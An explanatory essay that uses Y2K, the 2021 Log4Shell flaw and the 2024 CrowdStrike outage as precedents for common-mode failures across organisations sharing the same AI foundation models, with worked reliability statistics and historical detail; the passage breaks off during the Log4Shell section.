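# Y2K, Log4Shell and the CrowdStrike outage as precedents for failures of shared AI models

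## What it means for one shared component to fail in many places

Y2K, Log4Shell and the CrowdStrike outage were software problems, from 2000, 2021 and 2024, that each threatened or disrupted many unrelated organisations at once. In each case the organisations shared something that few of them had thought much about: a habit of writing years with two digits, a free piece of code for keeping logs, and an automatic update to a security product. Organisations in many sectors now build on the same few large AI models. People who study AI risk, and the insurers who may have to pay for the damage, have begun to ask whether a fault in one of those models could spread in the same way. The older cases are useful because they are over and the damage is on record.

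### Failing together, and failing in turn

A *common-mode failure* happens when several systems that look independent fail together because of a shared cause. For example, a couple might keep two cars so that one can stand in for the other. If both are the same model with the same weak battery, neither will start on the first hard frost.

A *single point of failure* is a component whose loss alone stops everything that depends on it, such as the only bridge to an island. In this case, nobody thought there was a backup. In a *cascade*, one system's breakdown causes the next. For example, a crash closes a motorway, drivers divert to the side streets, the side streets jam, and buses on the far side of town run late.

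Each of these failures needs a different remedy. The islanders need a second bridge. The couple need a different car or a bicycle, because a third car of the same model wouldn't help. On the motorway, the jam has to be kept from spreading. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate common-mode failure from propagation for the same reason, and warn that correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade. If a hundred firms fail on the same morning, they may have caused one another's failures, or they may have installed the same component. Both can also happen in one incident, when a shared cause disables the first group of firms and the effects then spread to the rest.

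### How a hospital and a bank come to share a model

A *foundation model* is a large AI model trained on broad data that serves as the base of many different products. Blier-Wong (2026) gives an example in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*. A claims adjuster notes that an injured person is getting worse, months before the medical bills rise. A language model trained on general text could detect the change and pass it to the insurer's own cost model, which would then raise its estimate for the claim. The insurer would not need to train a language model from scratch. The same model, given other documents and instructions, could summarise a hospital's patient notes or write code for a software firm.

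There are few such models at the frontier because they are so expensive to train. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that only well-resourced developers can afford it, but also notes that newcomers had begun to produce strong models more cheaply. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at about 80%. That figure deserves some caution, because the same paper says nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answering questions) rely on these three providers.

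An organisation can use a foundation model in two ways. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers and customers reach it over the internet, so the provider can change it for everyone. With an *open-weight model*, the customer downloads the *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, and runs a separate copy that stays the same until the customer replaces it. Many organisations don't make this choice themselves. When a hospital buys a note-taking product, for example, the vendor has already picked the model. If the hospital later switches to a rival product, that product may use the same model.

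Dependence on a shared component is hard to see from inside any one organisation. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with British finance, describes a shared dependency that individual firms can neither see nor reduce through their own controls. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has named concentration among model and infrastructure providers as one way AI could threaten the financial system. Departments within one firm can also share a model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers financial institutions whose customer-service, compliance and trading agents all call the same one. If these agents have the same blind spots, the compliance agent may miss the trading agent's errors.

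Writers on AI often use "single point of failure" for everything that can go wrong with a shared model, which includes two different kinds of failure. A hosted model that goes offline is a single point of failure for every customer without an alternative. If it stays online but makes the same mistake for all its customers, the result is a common-mode failure. Trout and colleagues are somewhat reassured that providers run several families of models with different weaknesses and that, by their account, most application developers keep a backup with another provider. This protects well against an outage but much less well against a wrong output, because nobody switches to the backup until somebody notices that the output is wrong.

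### One failure a month, four ways

Sharing a component matters even when it makes no single organisation less reliable. Suppose that each of 100 organisations has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, so that on average one fails each month. If the failures are independent, about 37 months in 100 have no failures and about 37 have exactly one. The chance that ten or more organisations fail in the same month is below one in ten million.

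Now suppose that all 100 organisations fail only from one shared cause. The average is still one failure a month, but 99 months in 100 have no failures, and in the other month all 100 organisations fail together.

Each organisation's own risk is 1% whether or not the failures are independent. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, expected losses also add up in the same way, but dependence changes the chance of many severe losses at once. That matters to those responsible for the whole group, such as regulators, repair crews and insurers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports the view of Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, that an insurer may be able to absorb a large loss at one client but cannot easily price the failure of an AI provider that hits many clients together. Insurers do cover hurricanes, which also hit many clients together. Unlike a faulty change to a model, though,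 a hurricane arrives from outside and has a measurable strength.

Statisticians measure the difference between the two cases by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Let *n* be the number of organisations, *p* the chance that any one of them fails, and *r* the correlation between any two, where 0 means that they fail independently and 1 means that they always fail together. The variance of the number of failures is then

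*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The formula includes *p*(1 − *p*) for each of the *n* organisations on its own. For each organisation, it also adds *r* times *p*(1 − *p*) for every one of the other *n* − 1 organisations, to account for their tendency to fail together.

If 100 organisations each have a 1% chance of failing in a given month, the average is one failure a month. When failures are independent, the variance is 0.99, so the monthly count typically differs from the average by about one. When they are perfectly correlated, the variance is 99 and the typical difference is about ten. Even a correlation of 0.01 between organisations roughly doubles the variance from the independent case, because it applies to 4,950 pairs.

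Adding more organisations does not reduce the risk that comes from the component they share. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019), a paper on website experiments, derives the matching result for an average. Its variance is that of a single item multiplied by (1 − *r*)/*n* + *r*, where *n* is the number of items and *r* is the correlation between them. As *n* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving only *r*. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* reaches a similar conclusion about finance, where the minimum level of systemic risk rises as firms concentrate on one provider.

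Engineers who design backup pumps and generators often use a simpler measure, the *beta factor*. It is the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting every copy at once. With a beta of 0.1, a tenth of each organisation's 1% monthly risk comes from a shared cause. The chance that all 100 fail together is then 0.1% each month, which works out to about once in 83 years. A month with ten or more failures becomes roughly 13,000 times as likely as it would be if failures were independent.

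The same number shows how little protection identical backups can add. Two independent generators, each with a 1% chance of failing, both fail one time in 10,000, and three all fail one time in a million. With a beta of 0.1, two fail together slightly more than one time in 1,000. With a third of the same make, all three still fail together about one time in 1,000.

The beta factor is crude because it assumes that a shared cause hits every organisation or none. Real faults often hit only those with a certain version or setting. The beta-binomial model allows for these partial failures and has the same variance formula. *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) applies this model to repeated experiments. For the 100 organisations, the model gives each month its own probability of failure, which is the same for all of them and is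 usually close to zero but occasionally high.

| How the 100 organisations fail | Average failures a month | Standard deviation | Chance of ten or more in a month | Chance of all 100 in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 1.0 | about 1 in 13 million | practically zero |
| Beta factor of 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Danger varies by month, correlation of 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | about 1 in 34 | practically zero |
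| One shared cause only | 1 | 9.9 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The two middle rows have the same average and almost the same correlation, but one describes a rare collapse of every organisation and the other describes fairly regular bad months that never take down all of them. So even an accurate correlation figure is not enough to show how bad the worst month will be. That also depends on how the shared cause reaches each organisation and which ones it misses.

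A record with no shared failures is not much help either. With a beta of 0.1, there is an 89% chance that the shared cause never occurs in ten years. An observer would see about one isolated failure a month over that decade and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the organisations were unconnected.

### The claim about AI models

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the same worry about AI in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They write that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. When many applications run on the same model, "faults in that model can propagate across all applications that depend on it", so a single vulnerability can cause harm in several sectors at once. They add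 that models from different developers may also share weaknesses, because separately built systems seem to process information in similar ways. Researchers have since tried to measure how often different models make the same mistakes.

Taken literally, the claim that a fault in one shared model can cause failures in many places is hard to dispute. If a thousand products send their questions to one model and the model is wrong, then all thousand have a wrong answer to deal with. But the claim leaves open how often such a fault occurs, how many users it reaches before someone catches it, whether they have another way of doing the job, and how long the repair takes. A fault that disappears within the hour is a nuisance even if it reaches every sector, but one that lasts for months in medical advice is far more serious.

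Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect trouble. Developers and regulators struggle to track everything people use a given model for, which makes thorough testing before release very difficult. Repairs after release also disrupt users who have come to depend on the model. Trout and colleagues offer some evidence to the contrary. By July 2026, attacks that would disable all AI agents in a short window had appeared only as demonstrations, and none had caused a major loss. They also argue that hidden flaws have less time to accumulate in a technology when its users rebuild large parts of it every few months. Going by the arithmetic above, though, a few years without a major loss would be unsurprising even if the risk were real.

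### A convention, a copy and a service

The historical cases can help with the open questions if we distinguish the ways in which organisations share things. They may follow the same *convention* without sharing a common object, as programmers did when they stored years as two digits before 2000. Thousands of people built the same assumption into separate programs, so there was no central place to fix it and each owner had to search for it. The closest AI equivalents are standard ways of connecting models to other software, such as the widely used Model Context Protocol, and the large overlap in training data that Hammond and colleagues expect to make correlated failures worse.

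Organisations may instead hold the same *copied component*, as they did with Log4j, the logging code behind Log4Shell. The fault has one origin and the component's developers can publish one correction, but each holder remains exposed until it finds and replaces its copy. Some holders do not know that they have one. Open-weight models spread the same way. A developer who discovers a flaw in weights that others have downloaded can release a better version but cannot make anyone install it.

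Finally, organisations may rely on the same *centrally updated service*. CrowdStrike's security software ran on its customers' own machines, but the company could send new content to all of them within minutes, and in July 2024 it sent a faulty file. Hosted AI models belong in this group because the provider can fix a flaw, or introduce one, for every customer without any of them having to act.

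## The Year 2000 date problem

Y2K, short for "year 2000", was a fault in the way computer programs handled dates. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would take 00 to mean 1900 instead of 2000. Organisations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing the fault before 1 January 2000. Little went wrong when the date came, and people have disagreed ever since about whether the repairs averted a disaster or the danger was never that great.

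### Two digits for a year

Early programmers left the century out of dates to save money. Memory on a large IBM computer in the early 1960s cost about $1 a byte, the space for one character, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, published in February 1999 by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Leaving out the "19" therefore saved $2 for every date in memory. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve in the 1990s, had written such programs decades earlier. He told Congress that he had been proud of the space he saved and had never imagined that the programs would last more than a few years (quoted in Thomas, 2017, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*).

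Memory later became about a million times cheaper, but programmers kept using two-digit years. New programs had to exchange data with old ones, and converting between two-digit and four-digit years added work.

Two-digit years cause errors when a program does arithmetic across the turn of the century. To find someone's age, it subtracts the year of birth from the current year. For a child born in 1995, this gives 99 − 95 = 4 in 1999 but 00 − 95 = −95 in 2000. One program might stop at the negative age, while another might drop the minus sign and continue with 95. According to Thomas, the payroll software at Berlin's German Opera treated a child born in 1995 as a 95-year-old and denied the parents a state family allowance.

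Expiry dates fail in a similar way. In 1999, a program that compares the current year, stored as 99, with a bank card's expiry year of 2000, stored as 00, rejects the card as long expired. Programs can also calculate periods of time that are a century too long. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250, or $2.50 a day, for keeping a film for 100 years.

Errors like these are easy to spot, but the Senate Committee warned that a faulty program might also produce wrong data that nobody would notice until much later.

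The Committee estimated that there were 36 million programs to search, in more than 500 programming languages, which ruled out a universal repair. Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems, told the magazine Slate in 2009 that a single company sometimes had hundreds of ways of storing and processing dates. The programmers shared only the assumption that every year began with 19, but that was enough for independently written programs to fail at the same midnight. Separately trained AI models may also share assumptions.

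In 1999 the international body that coordinated Y2K work warned, in a passage Thomas quotes, that backups might not help the small computers that control factory machinery, because the backup controller usually had a similar design and would fail with the main one. A related fault had already stopped an aluminium plant on 31 December 1996. The plant's software subtracted the number of days so far from 366, got zero on the last day of a leap year, and shut everything down because it accepted only positive numbers. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software but avoided a shutdown because someone warned the staff in time for them to override the system by hand.

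### Four digits or a pivot year

The thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year, so that a six-digit date such as 991231 became 19991231. Companies had to change every program that used a date, every file that held one and every system that received one from elsewhere. A supplier's computer that still expected six digits would misread the longer date, so companies had to coordinate the change with everyone they exchanged data with, which was slow and expensive.

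The cheaper repair, *windowing*, left the two-digit years in the data and had the program work out the century from a *pivot year*. With a pivot of 20, the program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. For the child born in 1995, it now subtracts 1995 from 2000 and gets the correct age, 5.

Two digits can only distinguish 100 years, so windowing chooses which 100 the program covers. With a pivot of 20, the window is 1920 to 2019. On 1 January 2020 the program reads the new year as 1920 and calculates the age of someone born in 1995 as −75. Some programmers avoided this failure by using a window that moved forward with the current date, although the program still could not cover more than 100 years at a time.

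*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, warned of trouble as each pivot year approached and when systems with different pivots exchange two-digit years. If a bank's system uses 20 and its customer's uses 50, the bank's system will read a loan due in "30" as due in 1930, and the customer's will read it as due in 2030.

Windowing seems to have been very common. Joho the Blog's *Y2K's 1% solution* (2020) repeats a *New Scientist* estimate that 80% of Y2K repairs used it, though it is unclear how anyone could have counted them. As 2020 approached, Computer Weekly quoted a warning about old bank software with a pivot of 20. Many of the people who made the repairs had retired, and their documentation might not be perfect.

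The best-documented failure at such a cut-off involved Splunk, a program that companies use to collect and search activity records from their other computers. Splunk's *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020* explains that the program recognised two-digit years only up to 19. From the start of 2020, copies without the fix could put the wrong date on incoming data. Searches then gave wrong results, and the program might keep or discard records at the wrong time. Nobody could correct the dates afterwards, so customers had to install the fix and load the data again.

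Splunk was founded in 2003, so its programmers probably built the same kind of limit into new software rather than inheriting it from a Y2K repair. The old version accepted years that began with 9, 0 or 1. Splunk's correction adds 2 to that list, which moves the limit to the end of 2029.

The cause of a better-known failure on the same day is less certain. About 14,000 parking meters in New York stopped taking cards on 1 January 2020, as did meters in dozens of other American cities that used the same software. City officials told CBS News that the software had an end date which the supplier had never updated. The supplier, in a statement included in NYC DOT's *DOT Issues Update on Credit Card Payment Outage at Municipal Parking Meters* (2020), blamed a wrongly configured anti-fraud setting. Ducklin, in *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?*, explains how windowing could produce a failure in 2020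 but doubts that it caused this one. The supplier had a correction almost at once, but the city had to send crews to the meters, and they had repaired only about 1,750 by 3 January.

### Getting rivals to compare notes

Each organisation had to search its own systems, but many owned the same equipment. When one hospital tested a heart monitor, every other hospital with that model needed the result. But companies had good reasons to keep such results to themselves. Customers might sue a manufacturer if it announced that a product was ready for 2000 and the product then failed, and competitors who exchanged information had to worry about antitrust law.

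In October 1998 the US Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited companies' liability for Y2K statements made in good faith and eased some antitrust concerns. A second law, the Y2K Act of July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits and encouraged companies to settle problems out of court.

President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the work in February 1998, under John Koskinen. It formed more than 20 working groups. A federal agency chaired each group, and an industry's trade associations were its members. The Department of Energy, for example, worked with the associations for electricity, oil and gas. According to the Senate Committee, industries also assessed one another, with telephone companies examining the power companies, banks examining the telephone companies, and the power companies examining both. The Committee thought there was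 too little time for top-down regulation, except in industries such as finance where regulators were already in place.

Private organisations also applied pressure. Thomas recalls that by 1997 most audit firms had told their clients that they would need assurances about essential systems before approving the accounts. Visa prepared to fine banks whose card machines could not accept the year 00.

Other countries mostly started later. About 120 sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and Koskinen later said that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. The UN and the World Bank then helped create the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which opened in February 1999. The center described its job as helping the people who made the repairs (International Y2K Cooperation Center, 2000). It sent a bulletin to correspondents in more than 170 countries about every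 ten days and held 45 regional conferences. During the date change, 159 countries reported their status to it.

Sharing helped make the work much cheaper. In 1996, repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code on a large business computer, and people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. According to the Cooperation Center, the price instead fell to a few pennies per line because automatic tools became very good at finding and correcting dates. Late starters could skip equipment that others had tested and found harmless. Everyone also knew the exact date the fault would strike, which is rarely true of a fault in an AI model.

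### January 2000

Before 2000, officials expected real trouble. In the Senate Committee's 1999 report, its vice-chairman, Christopher Dodd, said that the only question was how severe the disruptions would be. A year later, the committee's final report described hundreds of faults, most minor and brief. It estimated that the United States had spent about $100 billion on the problem, including more than $8 billion by the federal government.

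About $50 million in payments from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, arrived a day late. Several places had trouble with their 911 emergency telephone systems. The police of the Navajo Nation dispatched officers by hand until 19 January, after seven of their eight dispatch servers failed. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down.

The Pentagon also had trouble with a spy satellite system, which Thomas blames on a faulty Y2K repair. It could process no data from the system for two and a half hours, and the next repair left only a trickle of data from five satellites for several days. New Y2K-ready software also filled the government pages of Milwaukee's telephone directory with errors, and the telephone company had to reprint them.

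These lists are incomplete. The Committee could not verify every incident and noted that companies and governments had no incentive to report faults they could quietly correct. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center even though reliable news services had found some in those countries.

The most harmful fault that Thomas describes does not appear in the Committee's report, which came out less than two months after the date change. Nine British hospitals used a computer system called PathLAN to help estimate a pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The estimate depends on the woman's age, which the system calculated wrongly from January 2000. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The fault came to light because a health visitor in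 Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. This was *silent degradation*, a loss of quality that produces no crash or error message, and a count of breakdowns in the first weeks of January would have missed it.

The forecasts were least accurate for *embedded chips*, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts, pumps and X-ray machines. In late 1998 and early 1999, the experts expected 2–3% of them to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999, when much of the Y2K money had already been spent, put the rate at 0.001%, so the forecast was at least 2,000 times too high. Thomas cites a British government estimate of 7 billion embedded systems worldwide. A failure rate of 2–3% would mean 140 to 210 million failures, while 0.001% would mean about 70,000.

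Most of these chips had little to do with dates. When the food company Kraft tested 832 factory controllers, about 83 used the date, and only three or so of those had a problem. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) argues that engineers could hardly have let important equipment depend on the date, because changing the battery would have reset the clock and stopped the machine. The Cooperation Center adds that a "failure" in power or telephone equipment often meant a wrong entry in a report and did not interrupt service. Forecasters had too rarely considered what would happen after a chip got the date wrong.

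The feared cascading failures did not happen either. The Committee lists some on power lines in Pakistan but could not confirm that Y2K caused them. Elsewhere, according to the Cooperation Center, operators dealt with faults in important infrastructure without interrupting service to the public. Thomas thinks systems depended on one another less tightly than people had feared.

### Whether the money was needed

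The Australian economist John Quiggin had argued in the press before 2000 that the danger was exaggerated. His strongest evidence is that countries that did little to prepare fared about as well as those that did a lot. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Britain's Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some countries. Quiggin notes that little went wrong in these places, or in the schools and small businesses that had made few preparations.

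The Senate Committee admitted it was surprised by how little went wrong abroad, and offered several explanations. Foreign countries did more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than anyone had realised. Many organisations set their computers' clocks back to an earlier year, which kept the computers running but left the fault in place. Multinational companies repaired their foreign offices and factories and pushed their host countries to prepare. Where it was too late for repairs, people switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty to deal with faults as they appeared.

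Quiggin replies that the standard account predicted the worst trouble in places with old computers and few repairs. If the fault required a painstaking check of every device, it is odd that latecomers could borrow a solution at the last minute. If they could, Australia might have saved money by waiting too. This is a fair point about Australia, but not everyone could have waited, because somebody had to pay for the early testing and the tools that made late repairs cheap.

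Italy also did some work on the problem. Thomas reproduces the Cooperation Center's figures for spending in 1999, divided by the number of telephone lines as a rough guide to how many digital systems each country had. The United States spent about $195 a line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. But if these figures cover only that one year, they leave out most of America's earlier spending and make the gap look smaller than it was. Across 50 countries, the Cooperation Center's figures range from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, though it argues that the differences are smaller than they seem. Even so, Sweden spent 159 times as much as Bulgaria by this measure and neither had a serious disruption, which I think supports the sceptics.

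The Committee also lists faults in Italy: failures at courthouses in Naples and Venice, the loss of 1999 data at a court in Bari, and problems in 20 small town governments. These inconvenienced the people involved but were far less serious than the collapse that the travel warnings implied.

There was also evidence before 1 January 2000. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting systems had to handle the new dates then. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Quiggin points out that nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so the same ratio implied no such failures in 2000. This argument is stronger for accounting systems than for equipment that uses only the current date, because that equipment would not process a 2000 date until the year began.

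Quiggin favoured vigorous repairs to the few systems that had to work without interruption and *fix on failure* for the rest, which means waiting for a fault to appear and then correcting it. Before the date change, surveys had found that over 70% of companies had already had a Y2K fault, almost always without the public noticing. The President's council used this to explain why small firms had reported so few problems in January. Quiggin answers that if most firms could correct their faults so quickly, fix on failure was the right policy for most of them. The surveys suggest that Y2K faults were widespread but usually easy to tolerate.

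Martyn Thomas defends the effort by pointing to what people found before the deadline. Britain's Ministry of Defence discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. A Swedish nuclear operator set its reactor computers forward to 1 January 2000 in a test, and they shut the reactor down. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have made ships lose their steering. BP told its consultants that one error it found on its oil platforms justified its whole Y2K programme.

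Thomas is not a neutral source, since he ran international Y2K services for the consultancy Deloitte, but he also admits that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to sell their products. His examples show that some important systems would have failed without repairs, but not that a typical office needed to check equipment such as its fax machine.

The two sides differ most over what would have happened if many more organisations had waited. A fault that a programmer can correct in an afternoon may take weeks to fix if thousands of companies need the same few specialists at once. Quiggin expected the faults to be spread over many months, because financial programs look forwards and backwards by different amounts. A failure in Britain gives some support to both views. Card machines that HSBC supplied to shops looked four working days ahead, so they began to reject cards in the last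 days of December 1999. The fault came early, as Quiggin would expect, but it still hit thousands of retailers together, and they claimed $5 million in lost sales.

Quiggin also explains why so few managers chose to wait. A manager who skipped the repairs would face blame and probably a lawsuit if systems failed, but would get little credit for saving the company some money if they didn't. Spending too much carried almost no risk, because if nothing happened, the manager could say that the repairs had worked. He thinks this explains why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily and read one another's news.

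### The rats that never came

In *The last word on Y2K* (2000), the economist W. Brian Arthur tells a story about a German town just before the year 1000. The town hires rat preventers at great expense because of a rumour that the new millennium will bring rats. No rats appear, and the town fathers demand to know why they spent so much. The absence of rats does not show whether the preventers did their job or the rats were never coming.

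To tell the two apart, someone would need to know what happened in similar towns that hired nobody. Y2K offers only poor comparisons of this kind, partly because organisations did not choose at random whether to make repairs. Those that depended most on dates, such as banks, had the most reason to do the work, while a small shop could reasonably skip it. If the bank and the shop both had little trouble in January, the shop's experience is weak evidence of what would have happened to the bank without repairs. The repairs also reached customers who had not paid for them, since a small customer could often install the same update that a software company had made for a large one.

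The costs are almost as uncertain. Many companies used the deadline to replace old computers or finally list the ones they had. The US Commerce Department noted in 1999 that some of the spending had only brought forward purchases companies would have made anyway. So part of the $100 billion was not a cost of preventing Y2K failures.

Tests with clocks set forward prove that the fault was real and that some dangerous equipment had it. The low failure rate shows that the forecasts for embedded chips were badly wrong. Unprepared small businesses had few problems in January 2000, which is good evidence that most of them could safely wait. But none of this establishes what share of the money was well spent. Kappelman guessed 80–90%, as Slate reported in 2009, while Quiggin thought that most of it was wasted.

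Very few people tried to find out whether the repairs were worth their cost. According to Quiggin, Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion and accounted for it in a 17-page report that did not compare costs with benefits. In his retrospective 25 years later, he says hardly anyone has changed their mind. He accepts that the repairs mattered to large organisations with critical systems, but still thinks they wasted a good deal of other people's time and money.

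Companies could have run a better study in 2000 without much difficulty by keeping copies of their unrepaired software, setting the clocks forward, and measuring how much broke and how long the repairs took. Chrysler had done part of this in 1997, when it set the clocks at one of its car plants to 31 December 1999 and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. With repair times from a few hundred such tests, researchers could have compared the cost of waiting with the cost of preparing.

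## The Log4Shell vulnerability of December 2021

Log4Shell was a security flaw in Log4j, a free software component that programmers use to record what their programs do. An outsider could take control of a computer by getting it to record specially written text. Organisations had years of warning about Y2K, but most learned of Log4Shell on or just after 9 December 2021, at about the same time as attackers. Many then had to find out whether they had Log4j.

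### What a logging library does

Most programs keep a log, a running record of events such as logins, errors and requests for a web page. If a shop's website stops taking payments overnight, an engineer can read the log to find out why. The program has to add the time to each entry, separate serious errors from routine events, and start a new file before the old one fills the disk. The code for this is fiddly to write, so programmers usually get it from a *library*, a ready-made piece of code that they can include in their own programs.

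Log4j is a logging library for Java, a programming language common in business software. It dates from 1999, and volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation. The flaw in Log4j was the first case for the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the US government had set up to study major cyber incidents. According to the Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), programmers had built Log4j into thousands of other software packages and downloaded it 28.6 million times between August and November 2021. It was only the 252nd most downloaded component, so a flaw in many others could have spread at least as widely.

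### How a log entry could run a program

Log4j had a feature called *lookups*. A programmer could put a placeholder in a log message, and Log4j would replace it with a value, such as a setting on the computer. In July 2013, a member of the public asked for a new type of lookup and supplied the code. The new lookup used the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), a standard part of Java that finds things by name in a directory, which could be on another computer. The Log4j team reviewed the code and accepted it on 18 July.

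This was dangerous because Log4j looked for placeholders in everything it logged, including text from strangers. Java's default settings also allowed the directory's reply to point to a program elsewhere, which Java would then download and run.

For example, a website might log the name of each visitor's browser. The visitor's computer supplies that name and can send any text instead, so an attacker can send a placeholder containing the address of a server they control. Log4j treats the placeholder as an instruction and contacts the server, whose reply directs Java to a harmful program. Java runs it with the same permissions as the website, so the attacker may be able to read the customer database or install more software. The attacker needs no password, and nobody at the company has to click on anything. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity.

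*A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav et al., 2026) describes Log4Shell as mainly a design failure rather than an ordinary coding mistake. Log4j's JNDI lookup worked as its author intended, but nobody had restricted whose text could trigger it. Researchers showed at the 2016 Black Hat security conference how attackers could use JNDI lookups to run their own code, but nobody reported the problem in Log4j for another five years.

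The Board concluded that a careful review by someone who understood the security risks of JNDI could have found the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers lacked the resources for one. Log4j's developers said that automated security tests would have missed it. Finding it a few years earlier would not have saved users much work, because they would still have had to replace the versions already in use.

### Fifteen days from report to disclosure

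An engineer at the Chinese technology company Alibaba emailed Apache about the flaw on 24 November 2021, with a demonstration of the attack. Developers often *embargo* such reports, keeping the details private until a fix is ready. Apache considered this impractical because so many people used Log4j. Its volunteers also worked in public, so from 29 November anyone could read their proposed changes. They added the fix to Log4j's code on 5 December and posted a trial version the next day, without issuing a security warning.

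On 9 December the engineer wrote again to say that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. A security company called BoundaryX had posted a partly obscured screenshot of a working attack. The Board thought someone might have worked out the flaw by studying the trial version, but could not confirm this. Apache rushed to release the official upgrade, version 2.15.0, on 10 December.

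One technology company saw a jump in scans for vulnerable computers less than two hours after the flaw became public. Five days later, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. The Board found no evidence that criminals or governments had used the flaw before 9 December. The earliest activity, on 1 and 2 December, looked like someone testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration.

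Researchers then looked closely at Log4j and soon found more flaws. On 14 December they disclosed another way to run code, fixed in version 2.16.0. On 18 December they disclosed a flaw that could make a program unavailable, fixed in 2.17.0, and on 28 December one that attackers could use if they could change Log4j's settings, fixed in 2.17.1. A company that had finished upgrading on 13 December would have had to consider upgrading again three times before the new year. The Board heard from defenders who were confused about which version they needed and tired of installing new ones.

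The engineer's report may have caused trouble for Alibaba in China. Chinese rules require companies to tell the industry ministry about flaws in their own products within two days. Alibaba told the ministry about Log4j on 13 December, 19 days after the engineer had told Apache. News outlets reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with the company as punishment, though the Board could not verify the reason. The Board worried that such penalties would discourage researchers from reporting flaws to the people who can fix them.

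### Three layers down

Suppose a hospital buys an appointments system. The company that sells the system built its reporting feature with a free report builder. The report builder uses a search tool to find records, and the search tool uses Log4j to keep its log. The hospital and the appointments company both depend on Log4j, although neither chose it and both may be unaware of it.

The report builder is a *direct dependency* of the appointments system, because the company's programmers chose it. The search tool and Log4j are *indirect dependencies*, which came with the report builder. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a project can inherit a flaw from its indirect dependencies even when all its direct ones are secure.

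The fix has to pass up through the same layers. After Apache fixes Log4j, the search tool's developers have to release a version that includes the fix. The report builder's developers then adopt the new search tool, the appointments company adopts the new report builder, and the hospital installs the new appointments system. If each step takes a week, the hospital waits four weeks. If the search tool's only maintainer has stopped working on it, the fix may never reach the hospital by this route.

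Many Java packages depended on Log4j indirectly. A week after the flaw became public, Google (2021) examined Maven Central, the largest public collection of Java packages. It found that more than 35,000 packages, about 8% of the collection, had at least one affected version, and that only around 7,000 of these used Log4j directly. In over 80% of the affected packages, Log4j was more than one layer down. Google put the majority at five layers down and some at nine.

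These counts included a related component that turned out to be safe. The corrected total was just over 17,000 packages, or about 4% of the collection. The figures for depth come from the earlier count. Even 4% was unusually high, since the average security warning about a Maven Central package affects 2% of the collection and the median one affects less than 0.1%.

Programmers' habits also slowed the repair. A Java programmer usually names the exact version of each component, so the program keeps using an old version until somebody changes the version number. JavaScript programmers more often accept any new version within a range, so their programs can pick up a repair, or a new fault, the next time someone builds them.

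The appointments company can take a shortcut by naming the corrected Log4j in its own list of components. Java's build tools will then use that version instead of the one the search tool specifies. But the company's programmers must first know that their software includes Log4j.

Within a week, developers had released fixed versions of about 13% of the packages in Google's first count. Google considered this very fast but still expected the rest to take years. Across all earlier critical flaws in Maven Central packages, it found that developers had fixed only 48% of the affected packages.

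### A recall without a customer list

Apache could not write to Log4j's users about the flaw the way a car maker can write to registered owners about a faulty brake. Anyone could download Log4j without giving a name and put it in a product for other people to use. The Board found that there was no comprehensive list of Log4j's users or of the products that contained it.

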